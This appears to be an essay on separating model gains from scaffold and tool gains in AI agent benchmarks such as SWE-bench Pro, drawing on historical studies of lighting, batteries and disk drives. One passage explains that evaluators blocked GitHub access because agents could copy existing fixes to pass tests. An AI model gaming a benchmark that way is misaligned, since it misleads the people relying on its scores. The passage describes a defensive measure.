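# Measuring AI progress on functional tasks when gains come from scaffolds and tools as well as models

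## What does an AI agent's score measure?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, for example by reading files, running commands and correcting earlier mistakes. Companies sell agents that write software, search the web and handle customer requests. To compare agents, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. An agent's score is usually the percentage of tasks it solved, and rankings tend to list that score next to the name of a language model.

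The percentage also depends on the software around the language model, which decides what text goes into the model, runs the commands it produces and determines when the attempt is over. Engineers can raise the percentage without changing the model by improving that software or by giving the agent better tools or more computing time. A higher percentage therefore does not necessarily mean that models have improved.

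### One coding task, step by step

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes how Codex, the company's agent for writing software, handles a user's request. In his example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to the README, the text file that introduces a software project.

Codex puts this one-line request at the end of a longer prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt begins with general instructions, some specific to the model in use. It also lists the available tools, such as web search and a shell (a program that runs typed commands), and states which folders Codex may change and which folder the user is working in.

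The model then generates text, which in Bolin's example includes a request to run a command that prints the current README. The model can't run the command itself, so Codex runs it on the user's computer, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times. It ends when the model generates a message with no tool request, such as a note that the diagram is in place. Codex shows the message to the user and waits.

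In all of this, the model only turned text into more text. Its output included the commands to run, the content of the diagram and the message that ended the loop. Codex did everything else, including managing the history. The model keeps no memory between calls, so Codex sends it the whole history each time. When the history nears the limit of what the model can take in at once (its context window), Codex replaces it with a shorter version. The model therefore receives only the record of earlier steps that Codex has kept.

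In *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues write a basic version of such a program in about 60 lines. They report that an agent built on this plan solves up to 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, which put it a few points below highly optimized agents. Unlike in Codex, the model has to output the command "exit" to stop.

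Most of the later additions in their tutorial handle failures. If a command hangs, perhaps because the model has opened a text editor that waits for keystrokes, the program stops it after 30 seconds and adds an error message to the prompt. If the model formats a command wrongly, the program sends back an example of the right format. Any of these small repairs can turn a failed attempt into a successful one with the same model.

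### Model, scaffold, tool and system

The *model* is the trained network alone, with fixed weights (the numbers that training has set). The *scaffold* is the software that turns a model into an agent through prompts, tool access, memory, retries, checks and calls to other models. A *tool* is a program or service that the scaffold can run in response to the model's output, such as the shell in the README example. The *system* is the model together with its scaffold, tools and computing budget.

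The budget belongs on the list because every attempt has to end at some point. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents the research institute's own runs of the benchmark, reports a limit of two million tokens (words or pieces of words) of new text per task, plus a larger allowance for text the model has already processed. Models seldom reach this limit, but under a much lower one, the same model and scaffold would run out of tokens on tasks they could otherwise finish.

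Engineers don't agree on what "harness" and "scaffold" mean. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of a staff member's complaint that people at a large machine-learning conference kept explaining the two terms differently. Some use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the execution loop. The makers of Codex and of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, call the whole thing a harness. The distinction matters little for scoring, since a change to either part can change the result, and "scaffold" in the broad sense covers both.

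### Two ways to read one percentage

To grade an attempt on SWE-bench Verified, the evaluator runs the software project's own tests. The attempt succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass, regardless of how the agent achieved this. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* applies the same standard to an agent that books flights. The outcome to grade is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database, not whether the agent says the flight is booked.

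An AI agent's score is a *functional metric*. It measures a result someone wants, such as bugs fixed or flights booked, regardless of what produced it. A *model-level metric* attributes the result to the model, usually by holding the scaffold fixed or leaving it unreported. The same number can be both. If an agent fixes 55% of the bugs, that figure describes a system, and it becomes a claim about a model only when someone reports it with only the model's name.

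Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, find that people read agent scores as a property of the model, as a sign of progress in the field, or as a description of the agent that a customer would deploy. They argue that only the last reading is well defined. That seems too strict about progress in the field. A rising record for bugs fixed is a reasonable measure of what the field's systems can do, and it is misleading only when someone treats it as a measure of what the models can do.

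Zhang and colleagues accept that nobody deploys a model without a scaffold, which might make separating the two seem artificial. But they argue that a person choosing between two models, or ranking them, needs some way to isolate each model's contribution.

Tracking the two readings over time requires different records. In a *fixed-scaffold series*, successive models run in the same scaffold, so any rise should come from the models. A *best-system series* records the best result that any available system achieves on the task. SWE-bench publishes data for both. Its full leaderboard accepts systems of any design, including ones that make several attempts and review them. Its separate "bash only" list covers models run in the same deliberately plain scaffold, which has a shell and no other tools.

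Which series to use depends on the purpose. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and leading commercial products for finding out what the best AI can do. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues similarly recommend fixing the scaffold to one people will actually use when a leaderboard is meant to predict ordinary performance, and taking the best of several scaffolds when it is meant to find the maximum. Choosing a scaffold is part of *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Epoch AI warns that an evaluator who tunes a scaffold separately for each model may end up tuning it to the benchmark, which makes comparisons less reliable.

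Scaffolds that are meant to stay fixed also change. The plain scaffold behind the "bash only" list now receives the model's commands differently, and SWE-bench cautions that results from before and after the change may not be comparable. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together and re-ran key models. Scores improved significantly, and its default graph now leaves out results from before the upgrade. If the graph had joined the old and new results into one line, the upgrade would have looked like sudden progress in models.

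### Three models in two scaffolds

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organization, tracks leading models on it. A small comparison in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* shows the problem clearly. It covers GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, and its smaller mini and nano versions, all set to very high reasoning effort.

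CAIS ran each of the three in two scaffolds, Codex and Terminus-2. Terminus-2 gives the model a single tool, a terminal session into which it can send keystrokes. Harbor's *Terminus-2* describes this scaffold as a neutral test bed, and CAIS uses it for its public rankings to keep developers' own scaffolds out of the comparison. But Terminus-2 still adds steps of its own. When the conversation gets long, it pauses the work and makes three further calls to a model, one to summarize the history, one to ask what the summary left out, and one to answer those questions.

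| Model | Terminus-2 (CAIS) | Codex (CAIS) | Gain from switching to Codex | OpenAI's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 points | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 points | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 points | 52.4% |

In Terminus-2, the full model leads mini by 12 points and nano by 13. In Codex, its lead shrinks to 4.0 points over mini and 2.6 over nano. Mini in Codex is level with the full model in Terminus-2, and nano in Codex scores 1.6 points above it.

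Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. If each percentage comes from one attempt at each of the 731 tasks, chance alone gives it a standard error of about 1.8 points. Nano may therefore not really be better than mini in Codex, and even GPT-5.4's lead over nano there could be luck. GPT-5.4's 13-point lead over nano in Terminus-2 is too large for chance to explain.

Zhang and colleagues write a score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness, or scaffold, H. The lead of one model over another is then B(M₁, H) − B(M₂, H). If a better scaffold added the same number of points to every model, this lead would be the same in every scaffold. But GPT-5.4 leads nano by 13.1 points in Terminus-2 and by 2.6 points in Codex. The 10.5-point difference between these leads is an *interaction*, the extent to which a scaffold's effect depends on the model running in it. Which model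 is better, and by how much, can therefore only be answered for a given scaffold.

CAIS does not explain why the small models gained so much more. Epoch AI has also found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, perhaps because a strong model can manage with only a bare terminal while a weak one gets stuck. Another possible factor is that OpenAI makes both the models and Codex, and supplies Codex with model-specific instructions.

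The choice of scaffold can also reverse a ranking between companies. When CAIS ran both models with the Terminus-2 scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, 6.2 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In the companies' own announcements, GPT-5.4 was 4.3 points ahead, with 57.7% to Opus 4.6's 53.4%.

Naming the scaffold is not quite enough to show what a score measures. OpenAI's scores are higher than the ones CAIS obtained in Codex with the same models, by 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.7 for mini. The gap might be due to chance or to differences in the test environment. CAIS allowed 100 minutes per task on a machine with eight processors. It also hid each project's version history and blocked access to GitHub, which hosts the projects, because agents with a shell could otherwise look up the existing fix and pass the tests by copying it.

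More seriously, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. Some tests reject correct work because they require details missing from the task description, and others accept incomplete work. These flaws weaken any claim that the score is the percentage of bugs properly fixed. They matter less for the comparison between scaffolds, because all three models attempted the same 731 tasks with both. Broken tasks alone seem unlikely to explain why nano gained 14.7 points and GPT-5.4 only 4.2.

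The same audit reports that "frontier models" went from solving 23.3% of the public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI does not name a scaffold for either figure. If a different scaffold can add 4 points to one model's score and almost 15 to another's, some of that 57-point rise may have come from scaffolds, but we cannot tell how much from the two percentages.

### Two questions about progress

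A forecaster who extends a fixed-scaffold series leaves out gains in AI capability that come from outside the model. One who extends a best-system series includes those gains, but implicitly assumes they will continue at the same rate. The choice also affects forecasts of an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if scaffolds have much room left to improve, researchers should track their progress alongside that of models. They add that there may be little room left, and that their data do not go back far enough to show whether scaffolds have been improving steadily.

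Measures of the task can show jumps that don't appear in measures of the model. Suppose a new scaffold lets existing models finish a kind of work that no system could finish before. A best-system series for that work would rise sharply on the day the scaffold came out, but a fixed-scaffold series would stay flat because no model had changed.

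## How has progress been measured when one technology replaces another?

Economists faced this problem when studying the history of lighting. Between 1800 and 1992, households moved from candles and whale-oil lamps to gas and then to electric bulbs. A record of prices for only one of these technologies would not have shown the arrival of the next.

### Pricing light instead of lamps

In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, the economist William Nordhaus (1996) studied lighting because people have wanted the same thing from it, illumination, since Babylonian times, while the devices that provide it have changed completely. He measured the price of light rather than the price of lamps, using the lumen-hour as his unit. A lumen-hour is one lumen (a measure of visible light) for one hour, so an ordinary 60-watt filament bulb, which gives off 860 lumens, produces 860 lumen-hours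 in an hour.

For each device and date, the core of the calculation is a division:

price of a lumen-hour = price of a unit of energy ÷ lumen-hours the device gives per unit of energy

For some of the oldest devices, Nordhaus measured the light himself. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 20 pounds of wood in an open fire and recorded the glow with a Minolta light meter, then did the same with a Roman lamp full of sesame oil. HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* lists the efficiencies he arrived at, including these:

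| Device | Lumens per watt | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Spermaceti (whale wax) candle | 0.10 | |
| Whale-oil lamp | 0.13 | 1.3 times |
| Early town-gas lamp | 0.25 | 1.8 times |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 | 10.6 times |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 | 5.4 times |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 | 4.8 times |

Lighting efficiency rose about 680-fold from the candle to the compact fluorescent bulb. The filament bulb is the only device in the list compared with an earlier version of itself, and it improved 5.4-fold in 107 years. The steps between different devices multiply to about 124-fold. This figure somewhat overstates the contribution of switching devices, because the only gas lamp in the list is an early one, and the step from it to the filament bulb includes any later improvement in gas lamps. Still, someone who tracked only filament bulbs would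 have seen a small part of the progress.

Energy prices also changed over the period. Nordhaus combined prices and efficiency and found that light in 1992 cost one three-hundredth of what it cost in 1800, without adjusting for general inflation, as Bresnahan and Gordon (1996) report in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*. A conventional index, which adds up the prices of the things people bought to make light, instead rose three- to fivefold, according to *The Trouble with GDP* (2017).

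These figures roughly reproduce Nordhaus's best-known result, that conventional price indexes understated the growth in the output of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If the index shows the price tripling when it actually fell to 1/300 of its starting level, the calculated output is too low by a factor of 3 × 300 = 900. If the index shows a fivefold rise, the factor is 1,500. *Seven centuries of energy services*, a later history of lighting in the United Kingdom, also found that the cost had fallen by 2000 to less than one three-thousandth of its 1800 value.

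Nordhaus then extended the argument to the whole economy, where it is much weaker. Official data show real wages rising 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. Nordhaus guessed at the measurement error in other goods and services and estimated a rise of 40-fold on low assumptions and 190-fold on high ones. Charles Hulten calculated that these estimates imply the average American in 1800 lived on $430 or $90 a year in 1991 dollars, compared with $1,300 on the official figures. Bresnahan and Gordon find this hard to believe, and point out that people get less and less benefit from each additional lumen. The correction for light seems sound, but it can't simply be applied to everything else. Generalizing from a large gain on a single AI benchmark calls for the same caution.

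### How an index misses the switch

The conventional index goes wrong because of how statisticians add new products. Bresnahan and Gordon describe how this worked in the US Consumer Price Index in the 1990s. In the month when a new item replaced an old one, statisticians priced both and attributed the entire price difference to quality. After that, they tracked only the new item's price.

Suppose an oil lamp provides an evening's light for $1.00 in both year 1 and year 2. In year 2 an electric bulb appears that gives the same light for 20 cents, and in year 3 it still costs 20 cents. The index multiplies the price changes within each product:

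(lamp in year 2 ÷ lamp in year 1) × (bulb in year 3 ÷ bulb in year 2) = (1.00 ÷ 1.00) × (0.20 ÷ 0.20) = 1

The index shows no change, although an evening's light now costs 80% less. It leaves out the price of the bulb relative to the lamp at the switch, 0.20 ÷ 1.00. The agency treats the price gap as a quality difference, which in effect assumes that the bulb is 80% worse. Nordhaus's index includes the ratio, because lamps and bulbs both produce lumen-hours and he could compare them directly.

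The official index also missed gains because it added new products late. It did not include cars until 1935. According to one set of estimates in the same volume, car prices, adjusted for quality and inflation, fell by roughly 5% a year from 1906 to 1940. At that rate, they had already fallen by about three-quarters when cars were added to the index.

Comparing like with like works well for a product that hardly changes. *The Price of Nails since 1700* finds that the real price of nails fell by a factor of about 15 from its peak. Manufacturing changed enormously over those three centuries, but nails themselves changed little, so the index didn't miss a switch to a different product.

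### The same gap in AI scores

A fixed-scaffold series misses the gain from a new scaffold, just as the price index misses the gain from switching from lamps to bulbs. The series can't show the gain if the evaluator keeps the old scaffold. Adopting the new scaffold and starting a new series, as Epoch AI did after its February 2026 upgrade, doesn't solve the problem, because the gain falls between the two series and neither one includes it.

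The omission is a mistake in a consumer price index, which is supposed to approximate the cost of living, but it is deliberate in a comparison of models.

An evaluator can recover the missing step by running the same model in both scaffolds. But dividing the credit between model and scaffold is harder than it was for lighting. In the Center for AI Safety's SWE-bench Pro results, going from GPT-5.4 nano in Terminus-2 to the full GPT-5.4 in Codex adds 17.3 points. If we change the model first, it adds 13.1 points and the scaffold adds 4.2. If we change the scaffold first, it adds 14.7 points and the model adds 2.6. The scaffold therefore accounts for 24% or 85% of the same improvement, depending on the order.

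In lighting, the number of lumens a bulb gives per watt doesn't depend on the price of electricity, so the two factors can be multiplied. With agents, the model and scaffold interact, so no single correction factor works for every combination. A best-system series avoids this problem because it records only their combined performance.

### A century of batteries, cables and computers

Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined whether a record that always follows the best available device jumps when a new technology takes over. They studied information technology in 2006 and then energy. The later paper, *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008), classifies technologies by what they act on and what they do to it. Both papers cover three operations: storage, transportation and transformation. Batteries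 store energy, power lines transport it and engines transform it. Magnetic disks, data cables and calculators do the same for information.

Their metrics divide an output by a constraint that engineers have to trade off against it, such as volume, weight, time or money. For batteries, this gives watt-hours per liter, per kilogram and per dollar. The constraint matters because a bigger battery can store more energy without any improvement in the technology.

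Koh and Magee collected data from engineering journals, government reports, books and industry yearbooks. Most of their series cover more than 100 years, though the one for energy storage cost starts in 1950. They adjusted costs for inflation. They fitted each trend to the highest value in each period, whichever technology had achieved it, so each series is effectively a best-system series.

| Operation | Information metric | Gain per year | Energy metric | Gain per year |
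|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Information per unit of volume | 20.8% | Energy per liter | 3.7% |
| | | | Energy per kilogram | 2.8% |
| | Information per dollar | 26.2% | Energy per dollar | 3.1% |
| Transportation | Bandwidth | 18.9% | Power × distance | 13.2% |
| | Bandwidth per cable length per dollar | 19.1% | Power × distance per dollar | 4.3% |
| Transformation | Calculations per second | 36.8% | Power per liter | 4.6% |
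| | | | Power per kilogram | 5.3% |
| | Calculations per second per dollar | 30.9% | Power per dollar | 6.4% |

Information technology improved by 19 to 37% a year and energy technology by 3 to 13%. At these rates, capability doubles every two to four years for information and every six to 25 years for energy. The cost figures for energy are the least certain. Koh and Magee call their estimates of power-line costs unreliable, and the 4.3% figure has a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

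The study found steady exponential growth with no jumps in capability, even when one technology replaced another. As batteries moved from lead-acid to lithium, the energy they held per kilogram kept growing along much the same trend. High-voltage direct current began to replace alternating current on long power lines with no visible break in the trend. Individual technologies leveled off, but newer ones continued to improve. Of the 14 metrics, only power per dollar showed clear signs of stalling.

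That is good evidence that a functional series can stay smooth through a change of device, though there are important exceptions. The largest displacement in the data, from mechanical to electrical transmission of power, may have produced a jump. By 1890, electrical transmission was already perhaps 100 times better than belts, ropes and shafts, measured by power times distance. Koh and Magee have too little data from before then to tell how suddenly the gap opened. They concede that the trend at least became steeper and that there was "perhaps a modest capability discontinuity".

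Whether a functional series looks smooth also depends partly on which devices the researcher includes. Koh and Magee mention that mechanical and electronic storage improved exponentially for 80 years before overtaking printing on paper in information stored per dollar, around 1990. If the series had included paper, paper would have held the record until then, and the curve would probably have bent sharply upward once the newer devices passed it.

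Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on how fast the series normally moves. Koh and Magee judged continuity from logarithmic graphs and fitted curves, on which a doubling is a small step. A doubling takes about two years of ordinary progress for calculations per second, but about 25 years for energy per kilogram, where most people would call a sudden doubling a jump.

Koh and Magee attribute the smooth growth to the accumulation of knowledge. If each improvement builds on everything engineers already know, capability C grows in proportion to its current level:

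dC/dt = kC, so C = C₀ exp(kt)

This assumes that a new technology draws on the same knowledge as the old one. Koh and Magee note that if it doesn't, the rate of progress might change abruptly when the new technology arrives.

Koh and Magee suggest that information technology may have advanced so much faster than energy technology because it is more modular. A system is modular if engineers can change one part without redesigning the others. Machines that handle a lot of power are hard to build this way because energy losses and other side effects in one part affect its neighbors, so changing one part means reworking others. Information technology runs on little power, which keeps these side effects small and lets engineers improve the parts separately. Koh and Magee have not ruled out other explanations, such as differences in demand.

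An engineer can replace an AI agent's model without rewriting its scaffold, and this modularity suggests that agents should improve quickly. But the model and scaffold interact, so an engineer who changes one may need to adjust the other.

### How quickly a newcomer takes over

A better device can exist for years before most people use it. To describe the spread of new technologies, Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed an equation for *technological substitution*, the replacement of one technology by another that performs the same function:

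f/(1 − f) = exp[2α(t − t₀)]

Here f is the new technology's share of use, 1 − f is the old technology's share, t₀ is the date when each has half, and α sets the speed of the replacement. The left side is the ratio of new to old, which grows by the same percentage every year, while f follows an S-shaped curve from near 0 to near 1.

The model assumes that two technologies compete to meet the same need, and that a newcomer which has won a few percent of the market will go on to win all of it. It also assumes that growth slows as the old technology runs out of share to lose. Differentiating the equation makes this explicit:

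(1/f) df/dt = 2α(1 − f)

A new technology's share grows at a rate of almost 2α a year when the technology is rare, and the rate falls to α by the time it has half the market.

A convenient summary is the takeover time, which is how long the newcomer takes to go from 10% to 90%. Over that period the ratio f/(1 − f) grows 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, so the takeover time is ln(81)/(2α), or about 2.2/α.

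The formula can be applied to energy. Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978) found in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* that a new energy source takes about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the world market. The ratio of new to old rises from 1/99 to 1 in that time, so 2α = ln(99)/100, or about 0.046 a year. Dividing ln(81) by 0.046 gives a takeover time of about 96 years. Oil spread about four times as fast in West Germany, which implies a takeover time of about 24 years.

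No energy source captured the whole world market. Each peaked at a share of 60 to 70% because a newer one was already growing. Marchetti and colleagues therefore extended the model to several competitors and tried it on about 300 cases. In one test, they fitted the curves only to world data from 1900 to 1920. The largest error in the projections fifty years later was about 7%, for natural gas, despite a depression and a world war.

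Marchetti and colleagues also admit that the model cannot forecast the arrival of a new technology. Nuclear power had only about 2% of the market when they wrote, so they had to estimate its future share from plants already planned or under construction. For solar power or fusion, they assumed a start in 2000 and the same growth rate as nuclear power.

The equation contains no measure of performance. Fisher and Pry wrote, in a passage quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (Coccia, 2019), that the speed of a substitution "is not a simple measure of the pace of technical advance". That speed reflects how unequal the two competitors are. A modest improvement that is cheap to switch to can spread faster than a large one that requires new power lines.

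The same would be true of a new scaffold for AI agents. Suppose its share of users rises from 5% to 20% in one year. The ratio of new to old users goes from 0.053 to 0.25, so 2α is about 1.56 a year. If the model holds, the scaffold will reach 50% of users about 11 months later and 90% after another 17 months. These figures don't measure how many more bugs the new scaffold fixes. It might fix 15% more, or it might fix no more and be spreading because it is cheaper or comes bundled with a popular model.

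### What each curve can forecast

A capability curve like those Koh and Magee fitted can forecast how well the best device will perform at a future date, but not which device that will be, since it may not exist yet. The forecast assumes that engineers will keep finding replacements for technologies that level off. A substitution curve forecasts when a device that already has a small share of use will reach a given larger share.

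Forecasters sometimes fit an S-shaped curve to performance as well. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 forecasting studies and found that growth curves, which include S-curves, remain among the most popular tools. An S-curve may suit a single design that is approaching its limits, but Koh and Magee argue that it is wrong for the capability of a whole function. In *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, Magee (2008) fitted an S-curve to the data behind Gordon Moore's original prediction about computer chips. The curve put the upper limit below 10,000 components per chip, but by 2008 the actual number was about a billion.

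A simple exponential would have done much better there, and Magee counts more than 40 long-run cases that follow one. This evidence supports extending the trend in the best system's performance without assuming a ceiling just because the current design is improving more slowly. The approach doesn't carry over directly to AI benchmark scores, because the percentage of tasks solved cannot exceed 100.

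Forecasters can also compare the capability curves of rival technologies to estimate when one might overtake another. In Koh and Magee's data, capacitors held about one hundredth as much energy per kilogram as the best batteries, but they were improving by 14.8% a year, compared with 2.8% for batteries. If both rates continued, capacitors would catch up in about 42 years. A series that records only the best system would leave capacitors out until then. To make the same kind of estimate for AI agents, a forecaster would need separate records for systems that are behind but improving faster.

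## What happens when the parts stay the same and the arrangement improves?

The S-curve is a poor forecast for a whole function, but managers still use it to judge a single technology. It plots performance against time or against the effort spent on improvement. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) summarizes the usual explanation. Progress is slow while engineers are mastering the technology, then speeds up as they solve the early problems and more researchers and money arrive. It slows again when the technology nears a limit of size or scale, or when firms start investing in an alternative.

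A common formula for the curve is the logistic:

P(t) = L / (1 + exp[−k(t − t₀)])

P is performance, L is the ceiling, k sets the speed, and t₀ is the date when performance reaches half the ceiling. A manager who knew L early on would know when to look for a replacement, but L is hard to estimate from early data. Well before t₀ the formula is almost exponential, so a low ceiling with an early midpoint looks much like a high ceiling with a late one. For example, if k is 0.5 a year, a curve with a ceiling of 100 and its midpoint in year 10 reaches 4.7 in year 4, while a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and its midpoint in year 14.6 reaches 5.0.

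### When a part seems to have reached its limit

Clayton Christensen examined this problem in computer disk drives, which store data as magnetic patterns on spinning disks, in a two-part paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992). Drives improved through both *component improvement*, meaning better parts, such as the heads that read and write the data, and *architectural improvement*, meaning a better arrangement of the parts. Christensen collected the specifications of drives that manufacturers had announced since the mid-1970s, largely from the industry survey *Disk/Trend Report*, to compare how much different firms got out of the same kind of part.

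Part I deals with components. Their performance followed S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels in different firms. Some manufacturers got far more performance out of the older ferrite heads than others did before moving to thin-film heads. A physical limit should have flattened all the curves at about the same level.

Christensen suggests that the curve may flatten because managers forecast that the technology is maturing, rather than the other way around. Suppose 100 engineers raise a head's performance by 10 units a year. Their managers decide that the head is nearly obsolete and move 80 of them to its successor, so progress drops to 2 units a year. Performance plotted against time flattens as predicted, but plotted against effort it would still rise in a straight line, because each remaining engineer achieves as much as before.

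Firms that switched early to new components gained no strategic advantage over firms that kept extending the old ones. The same caution applies to a scaffold whose performance has stopped rising, because its developers may have run out of ways to improve the design or moved on to another project.

### A new arrangement of old parts

The term "architectural innovation" comes from Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*. They define it as a change in how a product's components link together that leaves the core design concepts behind those components untouched. An electric motor that turns a fan's blade is one such concept. Their scheme has four categories:

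| | Core concepts kept | Core concepts replaced |
|---|---|---|
| **Links between parts kept** | Incremental: a better blade or stronger motor for a ceiling fan | Modular: digital dialing instead of analog in a telephone |
| **Links between parts changed** | Architectural: a portable fan instead of a ceiling fan | Radical: central air conditioning instead of a fan |

Henderson and Clark treat these as matters of degree. A portable fan, for example, needs a smaller motor and housing than a ceiling fan. Often a change in one part starts the rearrangement. In the 1970s, a carmaker's engineers used their standard methods to design an engine hood in a new high-strength steel, which allowed thinner and lighter panels. In testing, the hood vibrated along with the engine. The engineers found that their methods had worked well for ordinary steel without anyone quite knowing why.

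Henderson and Clark tested their idea on photolithographic aligners, the machines that position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer so that light can transfer the pattern to it. They collected cost and sales data for every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The smallest feature an aligner could produce shrank from 15–20 microns to less than half a micron, at least a 30-fold improvement, while the core concepts stayed the same. Light sources, alignment systems and other components also improved greatly, so the gain can't be credited to rearrangement alone. But the industry went through four waves of architectural innovation, and each time a new entrant took the lead.

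In the earliest of these waves, whether the new machine counts as progress also depends on the metric. In a contact aligner, the mask touches the wafer, which can damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. A proximity aligner holds the two slightly apart, but light spreads out in the gap and blurs the pattern. The change therefore raises the percentage of wafers successfully processed but makes the smallest printable feature larger.

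### Curves that share no axis

In Part II of his paper, Christensen argues that a new architecture often starts out in a different market, where buyers care about different things. For this reason, he thinks the standard picture of technological substitution misdescribes architectural change. That picture puts two S-curves on one graph, and the new technology starts below the old one, crosses it once and ends up above it.

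Disk drives shrank from 14 inches to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5 inches between 1975 and 1990. According to Harvard Magazine's *Clayton Christensen on disruptive innovation* (2014), mainframe makers had no interest in the early 8-inch drives, which held too little data. Minicomputer makers wanted them, and yearly improvements eventually made them good enough for mainframes too. Similarly, 5.25-inch drives started out in desktop computers, 3.5-inch drives in laptops and 2.5-inch drives in notebooks.

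On a graph of capacity per drive, an early 8-inch drive is worse than a 14-inch one. The graph doesn't show its smaller size, which is why people bought it. The 8-inch drive can replace the 14-inch drive once it reaches the capacity that mainframe buyers need, even if the larger drive still holds more.

A series tracking the highest-capacity drive would therefore not have shown the 8-inch drive at first. A series tracking the most data that fits inside a desktop computer might have jumped when the 5.25-inch drive arrived. Someone tracking AI agents must also choose what to measure. A scaffold that makes a small model useful on a laptop may not raise the record for hard programming problems, but it could sharply raise the record for work done without an internet connection.

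The pattern in disk drives may not be typical of other industries, though. *Demystifying Disruption* examined 36 technologies in seven markets and found that those that initially performed worse than the established technology rarely disrupted firms. They weren't cheaper than the older technologies either, and established firms introduced them as often as newcomers did. This weakens any forecast that an inferior newcomer will eventually win, but it doesn't refute Christensen's point about the axes.

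### Long waits and sudden steps

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis challenged the S-curve in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). They followed 14 technologies in four markets: lighting, computer memory, display monitors and desktop printers. Most stayed flat for long stretches and then improved in sharp steps, rather than following a single S-curve. The performance paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes not at all.

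Sood and Tellis define three levels of innovation by what changes in the technology, to avoid judging an innovation by its effects. A platform innovation relies on distinctly different scientific principles, as optical disks do compared with magnetic ones. A component innovation uses new parts or materials on the same platform. A design innovation keeps the platform but changes the layout of the parts and the links between them, as when magnetic disks were made smaller. Design innovation corresponds roughly to architectural innovation in Henderson and Clark's scheme.

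Each line on the graphs follows a platform. A step in the line for magnetic storage could therefore come from a better head, a new layout or both, and the graph alone can't show which.

The later study by Sood and colleagues covers 25 technologies in six markets and includes a clear case of the lead changing more than once. Liquid-crystal monitors overtook cathode-ray tubes in screen resolution in 1996. Tubes then regained the lead for a few years, before liquid crystal won decisively in 2001. Sony had kept investing in tubes, while Samsung backed liquid crystal and became the largest maker of those monitors.

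Sood and colleagues also built a forecasting model in which each technology improves in steps separated by waits. They estimate the size of the next step separately from the wait before it. When steps come fast enough, progress looks much like a smooth curve. For filament bulbs, the average step was about 12% and the average wait almost 20 years. For magnetic storage, the steps averaged about 42% and came every 15 months.

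To test the step model, the researchers held back the last five years of data for each technology and tried to predict them. The median percentage error was 5% for the step model, 8% for the logistic curve and 12% for an exponential. Assuming that nothing would change gave an error of 6%, which beat every smooth curve. However, when the researchers gave the models extra information, such as a technology's age and the number of its competitors, the exponential and logistic curves tied with the step model at 7%. The step model still had a clear lead on the study's other measure, absolute error.

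Some of this flatness comes from the way the researchers collected the data. They recorded the best product on sale each year, so an improvement in the laboratory didn't count until a firm sold it. They also assumed that firms announce every improvement and that nothing gets better between steps. A steadily improving technology would still appear as steps in the data if firms released a new product only every few years. AI developers also release models and scaffolds on particular dates, so a best-system series will have steps even if the underlying research advances smoothly.

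These staircases can be consistent with Koh and Magee's smooth trends, because Koh and Magee tracked the best device of any kind, while Sood and Tellis tracked each technology separately. When several technologies take turns setting the record, one may improve while another has stalled, so the combined record has shorter flat stretches.

### Why tangled designs improve slowly

Koh and Magee suggested that modular technologies improve faster. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) turn that idea into a formula in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. In their model, a technology's total cost is the sum of the costs of its parts. An engineer repeatedly picks a part at random and tries a new version of it, which also changes the cost of every part that depends on it. The engineer keeps the new version only if the combined cost of the chosen part and those that depend on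 it falls.

If every part affects d parts, counting itself, then after many attempts the total cost c follows a power law:

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here t is the number of attempts, and γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single part. The cost falls more slowly when d is larger. The total number of parts does not affect the long-run rate.

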